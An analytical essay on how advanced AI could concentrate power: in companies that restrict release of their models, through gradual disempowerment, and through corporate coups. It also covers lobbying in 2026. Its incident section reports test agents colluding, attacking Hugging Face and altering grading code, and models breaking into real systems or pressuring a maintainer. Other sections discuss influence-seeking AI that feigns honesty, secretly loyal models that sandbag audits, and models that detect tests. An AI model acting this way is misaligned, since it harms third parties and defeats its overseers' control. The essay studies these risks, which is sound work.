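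A shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion but might not spread its benefits more widely. If AI progress is limited by how many experiments a company can run, the company with the most chips has an advantage that a newcomer cannot overcome with better software alone. If experiments are not the limit, a developer whose AI systems are slightly better at research could pull ahead of a rival with more chips. At present, the few companies with the most money to buy chips are largely the ones closest to automating research, so both cases favour them.

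### How restricted release widens the gap

A developer can benefit from a new model months before anyone else by using it internally. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on the model before their competitors could buy it.

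Outsiders who look only at released models can miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models fit a steady pace except for a single jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. For METR, one of the most useful dates was therefore the day most of Anthropic's employees could first use a model.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to limit access. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

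The partners did protect many people who had no access, since a repair to a common web browser helps everyone who uses it. But a bank outside the group had to wait while JPMorgan Chase could search its own systems for flaws. A private company had chosen the partners, and several were already among the most powerful companies in the world, so a safety measure can give such firms the same advantages as favouritism would.

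Anthropic now uses a less restrictive arrangement. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it released one underlying model in two forms in November. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do research in those areas can apply for Mythos. Access therefore differs only in the dangerous subjects. The arrangement works only if the safeguards hold, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies for Mythos.

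Anthropic's current pause in general releases protects the public from criminals who would use a stronger model, but it also means Anthropic's own staff can get further ahead of everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and between countries, to keep access to frontier AI, to prevent extreme concentrations of power. Letting outside researchers and government evaluators use a model before its release would widen access somewhat without giving the model to criminals.

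### What experts expected

Between September and November 2025, before METR's assessment, 272 experts from 37 countries rated concentrated power among the five most severe AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed them for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

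Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments took no new measures (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

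The 18% chance of catastrophe covers very different outcomes, not only a company taking over the world. The definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved a loss of more than $100 billion (about a seventh of Walmart's annual revenue), more than a million deaths, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Some participants nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Such biases affect the percentages more than the differences between risks. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the experts expected the chance of catastrophe from competitive racing to fall from about 17% to 7%, but the chance from power centralisation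 to fall only to 11%. One participant said that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes alone can do little about that.

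## How control passes from people to AI systems inside a company

The company with the most capable models also has the most to gain from using them in its own research. Its staff may stay formally in charge, keeping their job titles and their right to say no, while understanding less and less of what they approve.

Safety engineers often treat an organisation as a control loop, in which a controller watches a process and corrects it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A controller can fail because its picture of the process is out of date, its information is wrong or its instructions arrive too late. A research manager whose AI agents write the progress reports could fail in all of these ways, even if every agent worked as its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish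 *active* loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss makes active loss easier, because an AI system that misbehaves is less likely to be caught.

### From writing code to making decisions

AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so engineers have far more to review. Suppose an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code now receives eight times as much, in line with the increase at Anthropic. Reviewing it all with the same care would take the whole working day. The engineer can delay the work, skim the code or ask another AI to review it.

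AI reviewers help most when they make different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code. If each reviewer misses 10% of serious flaws, three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would all miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time, but three copies of one model might all miss the same 10%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such failures are hard to spot. When every agent confidently reaches the same wrong conclusion, the result looks well checked to an operator.

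AI agents can then take over experiments, choosing the settings, running 200 experiments overnight and summarising them by morning. The researcher still decides what to try next, but chooses from options the AI has drafted, based on results it has selected. Managers can end up in the same position when AI drafts their memos on how to divide the chips or whether a model is safe to release. They can reject any recommendation, but they would need an independent source of information to know which one to reject.

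The faster AI gets, the more speed a company loses by putting people back into the process. Suppose agents take two hours to run a round of experiments and a person takes six hours to check it. Dropping the check makes the company four times as fast. If better agents need only 12 minutes, dropping it makes the company 31 times as fast, so a rival that skips the check gains a much larger advantage.

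This example exaggerates the pressure somewhat. A company can check several rounds at once or concentrate on the riskiest changes, and undetected mistakes also cause delays. Automated monitoring like OpenAI's is much faster than waiting for a person, so a company can use it even in a close race. But the staff then have to trust the monitor, and engineers who have not read the code for a year may struggle to take over if it fails.

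### Measurable goals and influence-seeking AI

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, describes where this kind of delegation could lead. Christiano doubted that a single malicious AI would suddenly overpower everyone, and expected the trouble to come from two features of machine learning.

Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade voters by trial and error because it gets quick feedback on whether they change sides, but it cannot learn to help them choose well this way because nobody can quickly measure how well they chose. Christiano argues that as AI improves, society gets better at hitting measurable targets than at achieving what those targets stand for. In his account, companies at first profit by serving customers, but eventually profit mostly by manipulating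 them and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

People can correct a bad target once they notice it, and at first they do. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, so they hand that job to AI too and again judge the results by something easy to measure. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People may never reach a point where they all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer for a while.

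Christiano's other concern is AI that seeks influence for its own sake. Training tests many patterns of behaviour and keeps the ones that score well. An AI that wanted influence would also score well, because scoring well is how it gets put to use. If its trainers reward it for seeming honest, it has a reason to seem honest. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes a model gradually, so it might settle on the intended goal before it was sophisticated enough to pretend. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

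These systems would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. People could also lose control without any visible disaster. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and discover that their emergency response depends on the same machines.

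### Companies that nobody steers

In Christiano's account, the outcome depends heavily on what goes wrong inside the AI. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives more weight to competition between the companies that use the AI.

In his story, technology firms sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon manages staff directly, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The mostly automated companies find it quicker to trade with each other, first in materials, construction and utilities. With robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The companies' workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys cheap goods.

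The boards of these companies can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts find no harm to consumers because prices are low. A government that wanted to shut the companies down would have to fight both them and the people who depend on them. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

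Critch then retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks automating themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will usually get there even if the person in front wanders off. In the production web, competition keeps the process going by eliminating slower producers, so fixing or closing one company would achieve little. Critch wants researchers to look for ways to reduce the competitive pressure.

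Shareholders may not stop control from passing to an AI system. If an automated chief executive keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants, the AI is misaligned, and better technical work might have prevented the problem. But a board might also knowingly accept some drift. If every competitor had told its AI to stop asking for permission, a board that still met weekly with its own AI could lose the business.

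No group of companies is close to running itself today. AI developers still depend on human engineers, people who build data centres, and chip factories in Taiwan. A self-running group of companies, or "production web", would need capable robots as well as capable software, so people could lose control of an AI company's research department many years before they lost control of the wider economy.

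### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors turned such stories into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that this will continue.

People influence companies and governments partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly by being needed. A company has to offer wages that people will accept, and a government needs soldiers who will follow orders and workers who will pay tax. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work instead, people lose that influence, and their votes and purchases may count for less too.

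Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people. A human employee may refuse to exploit a loophole or fail to find it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow such incentives more effectively and so produce worse results under the same rules.

Losses in one part of society then spread to others. A company that replaces its workers with AI has more money to lobby for laws that favour automation and to persuade the public that automation is good. The new laws bring it more money. AI could also produce much of what people read and watch, and even provide companionship, which might make it harder for people to organise against the change. People could end up unable to influence decisions or command resources, perhaps even the resources they need to stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent.

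Kulveit and colleagues say that people could still lose control to AI systems even if each system followed its designer's intentions, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz (2025) agrees with the argument but expects these remedies to fail under competition. He questions the value of human oversight if the overseers do not understand the decisions and know that they will probably lose their jobs if they slow things down. That is already a danger inside an AI company, where the overseers' employer is one of the competitors.

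### Would owners, voters and aligned advisers keep control?

The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, finds the argument clever but unconvincing. He argues that people will own the AI systems and that a critical mass of those systems is unlikely to collude against humans. American and Chinese systems, for example, have little reason to work together. Cowen therefore expects "checks and balances forever". Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't depend on collusion. He argues that owners who let their AI act freely would outcompete those who insist on approving its decisions, so the owners left in business would be those who had handed their decisions to AI.

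Whether he is right depends on how much keeping people in control slows a company's growth. Suppose companies that hand everything to AI grow 10,000-fold. If a cautious company's growth rate is 5% lower, it grows about 6,300-fold and ends up 37% smaller than its rivals, which it could easily survive. If human approval cuts its growth rate to a quarter of theirs, it grows only tenfold and ends up a thousandth of their size. A company is probably closer to the first case if its owners need to approve only a few major decisions, and closer to the second if they want to understand every step.

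Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the theory either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. An investor can tell a loyal AI to make as much money as possible and still decide later how to spend it. The head of an AI company can ask a loyal adviser whether a proposed reorganisation would leave them powerless. People with power usually want to keep it, and they could act on that advice without coordinating with anyone.

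In a reply under Mowshowitz's essay, one of the paper's authors argued that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. For example, several states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree on how to share power. The author was unsure about this, and saw the main open question as whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

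Formal authority can also outlast real power. British governments act and collect taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide laws or spending. A company's board could become similarly ceremonial. However, English kings lost their power largely through rebellions and the threat of more, so this history gives little support to the idea that rulers lose control without noticing.

Voters may also notice control passing to AI systems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. These scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that hold the process back. People also react to what they expect. Depositors who fear a bank will fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of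 very powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before the AI arrives.

Some resistance has already begun inside the companies. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. But opposition has to come while people can still make a difference by striking, resigning or voting, and it might lead to conflict instead of better control.

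These objections are strongest when applied to people at the top. The founders of an AI company have the authority to demand loyal advisers and a strong reason to do so. An ordinary employee or voter who owns few shares gains much less from an AI that is loyal to its owner. If alignment works, the more likely danger is therefore that a few people keep control while everyone else loses it.

### Why models inside the company matter most

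Outsiders have little chance of intervening if they do not know which AI systems a company uses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that governments and researchers have paid too little attention to internal deployment. Much outside scrutiny begins only when a model is close to release.

Apollo warns that a misaligned model doing AI research could influence how the company builds and tests its successors, and that staff might not notice until later models had inherited the problem. It also warns that a company could use internal models to build an enormous lead without the public or the government knowing. Apollo recommends that companies apply safety rules before internal use begins, limit what each model can access, and share some information with governments.

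These dangers remain even if a company refuses to sell a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Withholding such a model keeps it away from criminals, but the company may still let it write code for the next one. A model could be too dangerous to sell but safe enough for a few trained researchers to use, so the employees' view does not prove that internal use is reckless. But when a company withholds its riskiest systems, customers and independent researchers cannot judge them by testing its products.

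Internal use has some safety advantages. A company can record everything a model does, restrict it to a few tasks and switch it off without disrupting thousands of customers. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company uses these advantages. Even METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models during its assessment. Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model can help build the next one, which deals directly with this problem, though two weeks may be too short to find a flaw that a model is hiding.

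### What happened when agents escaped their tests

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which led OpenAI to pause training, began during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

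This is close to what Christiano predicted about measurable goals. The agents tried to find out about the score and raise it, even at the expense of an outside company. The episode also shows that hundreds of agents can work together without anyone telling them to, but it does not show that they wanted influence beyond the test.

On 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). Of all the year's incidents, this one most resembles the start of an AI takeover, because the agents interfered with the system their developer used to judge them. But controlling how a company trains its next model is much harder than altering a test, and an AI would need to keep that control after engineers started looking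 for it.

OpenAI failed to prevent intrusions by its agents and was slow to discover them. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) relays press reports of several intrusions that came to light afterwards. OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company learned of it only because researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the evidence. Another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

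Employees warned OpenAI's management months before the Hugging Face attack that it was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to New York Times reporting cited by Görgen. If the report is accurate, it links commercial pressure to a failure of control more directly than any of the economic models can. A legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI over the attack, Görgen reports. California filed a separate suit in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), so a court may examine how much the company knew.

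Anthropic had similar problems. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the models had also behaved badly by dismissing signs that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

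In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. But when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests.

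The incidents are good evidence that leading companies can fail to contain their agents and take weeks to discover the failure, but much weaker evidence that AI is about to take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the rest. After an initial failure, the harm would still have to spread, and people would have to fail to stop it and be unable to recover. In 2026 OpenAI could still halt its models, and the agents were mostly pursuing tasks that people had given them. More capable agents might be harder to stop, but these cases do not show how much harder.

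### Few developers or many

Concentrating AI development in fewer companies changes the risk of an AI takeover in several ways. Suppose each developer's AI has a 5% chance of turning against people. The chance of a takeover then depends on how many of these AIs would have to turn for it to succeed, and on whether a common cause could turn several of them.

| Developers | What a takeover requires | Chance |
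|---|---|---|
| One | Its AI fails | 5% |
| Five, with unrelated failures | Any one of the AIs fails | 23% |
| Five, with unrelated failures | At least three of the AIs fail | 0.1% |
| Five, sharing the same flaw | All of the AIs fail together | 5% |

Five developers are much more dangerous than one if a single failure is enough for people to lose control, but much safer if the other developers' AI systems can detect and contain the one that fails. Racing raises the risk in either case. If competition doubled each developer's risk of failure from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the five would fail would rise to 41%, and the chance that at least three would fail would rise to 0.9%.

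Having fewer developers also means more people can study each system. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says people have a better chance of understanding AI if there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each deployment. A regulator with 50 inspectors could send them all to one company or ten to each of five. But a dominant company might use its freedom from competition to cut safety staff, and the inspectors would have no similar company to compare it with.

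If banks, hospitals and ministries all rely on one company's model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared models and infrastructure can turn isolated failures into correlated ones. Having several developers may offer less protection than it seems to, because distillation can pass on a model's weaknesses along with its abilities, and companies that copy each other's safety methods may all miss the same problem.

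Rivals' AI can contain a failure only if it is nearly as capable as the AI that failed. Several developers of similar strength might therefore be able to contain failures in each other's systems. If one pulled far ahead, the others might still be close enough to make it hurry but too weak to help if it lost control of its AI. A company could get some of this protection by having another developer's model check its own, but it would then have to show its most valuable code to a rival's AI.

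## How a company could gain power over a government

A company that keeps its AI under control can still endanger everyone outside it. If its models reliably obey its leaders, those leaders could use them against the government that regulates the company. They might seize power by force, grow so rich that ministers would not dare oppose them, or win over the people who write the rules. Seizing power by force would require AI much more capable than today's models, but winning over rule-makers requires only money and access, which AI companies already use.

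### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the people an order would harm. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes this as a significant check on the US president too, because soldiers and civil servants have their own values and interests.

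A coup is hard to organise because it needs many helpers. Suppose a plot requires 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 50 go along is only about 8%. If AI systems did most of the work and the plot required just five people, the chance would rise to 77%.

A soldier is more likely to join a coup that looks certain to succeed, so real conspirators' decisions are not independent, although this calculation assumes they are. In mature democracies, such expectations protect the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Worldwide, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

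### How AI could replace the helpers

In a 2025 analysis, the research organisation Forethought argued that advanced AI would make a coup easier in three ways. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader, AI systems could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design. All three depend on AI far more capable than the models of 2025.

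Open loyalty to a leader could come about through ordinary business decisions. In one of Forethought's examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical orders too, but managers say this would hurt productivity. There may be no law against building a hidden loyalty into the next model, in which case the AI would carry out an order to do it.

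A corporate coup is more likely to depend on secrecy than a coup by a head of state, who can openly ask for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief. The chief executive of a company has no such claim on an army. The executive could, however, have loyal AI researchers build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to the models after them. Years later the army might buy one of those models. It would presumably test the model thoroughly, but the tampering would already have happened inside the company, and the model could try hard to pass the tests.

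Exclusive access to its best AI models could help a company gain power over a government even if the army bought nothing from it. Companies already use their best models before anyone else can, and faster research would make each month of that head start matter more. Ordinary employees might lose access to the most dangerous models while executives kept it by saying they needed it for their work. An executive with far better hacking tools than anyone else could try to take over automated weapons that the state already owned. If one company's AI had designed most of those weapons, they might share the same flaws.

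Each of these advantages helps to create the others. An openly loyal AI can install secret loyalties without any human knowing. A secretly loyal model can deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate its owner's capabilities. It can also give its owner's opponents bad advice.

Forethought also imagines a coup in which a company builds its own force instead of tampering with the army. The company automates its own research and then most physical work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds a vast number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones, which overpower the country's leaders and patrol the capital. The weakest part of the story is the assumption that the government would let one company build an industrial base that could produce weapons within weeks,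 and would start to worry only once the factories were running.

### Whether auditors can find a secret loyalty

Independent auditors could check a model for secret loyalties before it goes into use. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well this might work by training three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight model, to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out, and otherwise behaved almost exactly like ordinary assistants.

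Auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing unless they knew whom the loyalty served. Telling them when the model would act on that loyalty did not help. Once they knew the politician's name, no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on the three models. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out the suspicious examples even when they made up a small share of the data, although it became less precise as that share fell.

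The largest of these models was small by frontier standards, and its loyalty covered a single kind of behaviour. A broader loyalty might be easier to notice because the model would act on it more often, but a more capable model might hide it better. The auditors in these tests could not look inside the models. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which researchers found hidden objectives by looking inside a model.

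Auditors therefore need access to a model's internals and training data, which companies guard closely. They also need to know that the data is genuine, since an executive who had ordered the tampering could give them a clean copy. Forethought recommends that auditors also see the training code, its change history and other logs. It also wants computer security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from interfering, which puts the security team in an awkward position because it works for them.

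### A state that needs one company for its defence

A company could gain power over the state even if nobody there planned a coup. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use AI to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and police may need it to stop intelligent drones.

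A government's reliance on AI companies is manageable while several of them sell similar models, because a government that distrusts one model can use another to check it. But if AI research accelerates sharply, the leader's models could become so much better that no other AI could defend against them. Cotra writes that people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The army and the police would then depend on a single company. If that company had trained its AI to put the chief executive's orders above the legal chain of command, the government's AI agents would in effect work for the chief executive. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

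The United States is not in this position today. When President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, other companies had comparable models to sell. In Cotra's scenario, a president who gave the same order would leave the country undefended.

Keeping several companies at the same level would prevent such dependence, but Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less time for safety. Cotra is more interested in two legal requirements. Companies would have to sell any model they used internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check compliance.

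The requirement to sell every internal model would conflict with keeping dangerous models away from criminals. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that companies share capabilities that are too risky to release with many of their own staff, auditors, and both the executive and the legislature, so that no single group has exclusive access. Governments would buy military AI from several independent developers. LawAI proposes that Congress approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate confirms senior officials.

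One reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. That would protect the state from the company, but whoever ran the state could still use the AI against the public.

### Why a corporate coup might fail

States have armies and control the land where data centres stand. No AI developer today could stop troops from occupying its buildings, police from arresting its executives, or an electricity company from cutting its power.

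The East India Company is a partial precedent, since it could conquer foreign states but could not defy the British government. In the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men and ruled much of India, yet it depended on a charter from the British Parliament. After the rebellion of 1857, Britain took over the company's territories and troops.

An AI company would therefore have to gain a decisive advantage before its government noticed and acted. Hidden progress inside the company makes this more plausible, and so does the dependence Cotra describes, since tanks are of limited use to a state if the company's software drives them. But software cannot build an army by itself, and as long as robots are scarce and chips come from factories in other countries, a company would find it very hard to arm itself unnoticed.

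Employees are another obstacle. Forethought accepts that secretly installing a loyalty in a prominent AI system would be very difficult at present, because it takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. This protection lasts only as long as the company needs those colleagues. If AI does the research and reviews the code, employees who would have refused to help may never learn about the plan.

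A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. An executive who suspected that the company's models had their own goals would be foolish to give them control of an army. According to Forethought, this risk deters people only if the misalignment is obvious. A model that hid its true goals might help its owner seize power and later take that power for itself. Misalignment therefore reduces the plotters' chance of ending up in charge more than it reduces the government's chance of being overthrown.

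Modest safeguards may still prevent many attempts. Forethought expects that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. A rule requiring the company to log every use of its most powerful models would not stop a determined chief executive who could abolish it. But abolishing it would alert other people, and an executive who had never planned a coup might not go to the trouble.

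### Could one company outgrow the world economy?

Wealth might give a company power without any weapons. Suppose a firm produces 1% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 5%. The firm's output starts at 1/99 of everyone else's, and each year this ratio grows by a factor of 2/1.05, or about 1.9. After *t* years the firm's share of world output is

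1 / (1 + 99 × (1.05/2)^*t*).

| Years | Firm's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 64% |

The firm would produce more than half of world output after just over seven years, when its output would be about 1.4 times what the whole world produces now. It would already be formidable in less than four years, when it would account for 10% of world output and be larger than any national economy except those of the United States and China.

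The result depends on the firm continuing to double every year. If it grew by 50% a year instead, it would need about 13 years to pass half. If it doubled for three years and then slowed to 20% a year, it would need 23 years.

Trade makes such a rise less likely. Customers buy AI because they expect to gain from it, whereas the example assumes that the firm's success barely helps anyone else. An insurer that cuts its costs with AI can charge less, and its customers can spend the savings elsewhere. The rest of the economy would then grow faster than 5% a year. If it grew by 50% a year, the firm would need 16 years to pass half of the economy, even if it kept doubling. Competing AI developers would narrow the firm's lead in growth further by forcing it to leave more of the gains to its customers.

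The firm could rely less on customers by having its own robots build mines, power stations and factories, but it would then reach physical limits sooner. If it started with 10 gigawatts of electricity and its needs grew in line with its output, after seven doublings it would use 1,280 gigawatts, more than a third of what the world generates today. Better chips and software would reduce that figure, but the firm would still need materials for its power stations, as well as land and permits, which governments control.

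Governments can also tax the firm or split it up. If the firm doubles each year by reinvesting its profits, a 50% tax on those profits would cut its growth to 50% a year. With that tax alone, the firm would pass half of world output almost six years later than it otherwise would.

However, a government that collects so much revenue from one company may come to depend on it. Forethought compares this to the *resource curse*, in which rulers who rely on oil or mineral revenue have less reason to answer to their citizens. A finance minister whose budget depended on a single AI company would hesitate to close its data centres. The company could also threaten to build its next data centres abroad. Its wealth would therefore matter more for the political influence it brings than for its share of world output, and a company can buy that influence long before it is larger than any national economy.

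### Lobbying and the 2026 US elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, about half of which aimed to reduce harms from the technology.

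These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter averaged about $7.7 million an hour, so one hour's revenue would have covered all the lobbying by Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. These companies could spend many times more on lobbying if they thought it would work.

AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to *super PACs*, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The industry had also given millions of dollars towards Trump's inauguration, and Campaign Legal Center argues that this bought it influence over policy.

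The industry funded two rival networks, described in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

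The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally. The side that spent more lost, so the result is poor evidence that money decides such races.

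Spending on the general election achieved even less. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest sum, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes several Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. Sam Altman had admitted in October that AI money in politics was not working.

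Super PACs can make themselves look more powerful than they are by supporting candidates who would win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main network, on which the AI groups modelled themselves, advertised a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that the network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White also notes that much of a super PAC's power comes from legislators' fear that it will spend against them. A politician may drop a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign, and no election result would reveal this. Public defeats such as those of 2026 make the threat less frightening.

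Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First, which supports stricter rules, outspent its rival in the New York race. A network that depends heavily on one AI company for money still gives that company political power, even when the network asks for stricter rules. AI now gets too much public attention for companies to win every argument quietly. But they tend to have the most influence over technical details that few voters follow, and the definitions and exemptions in a bill still rarely make the news.

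### Jobs, contracts and AI advisers

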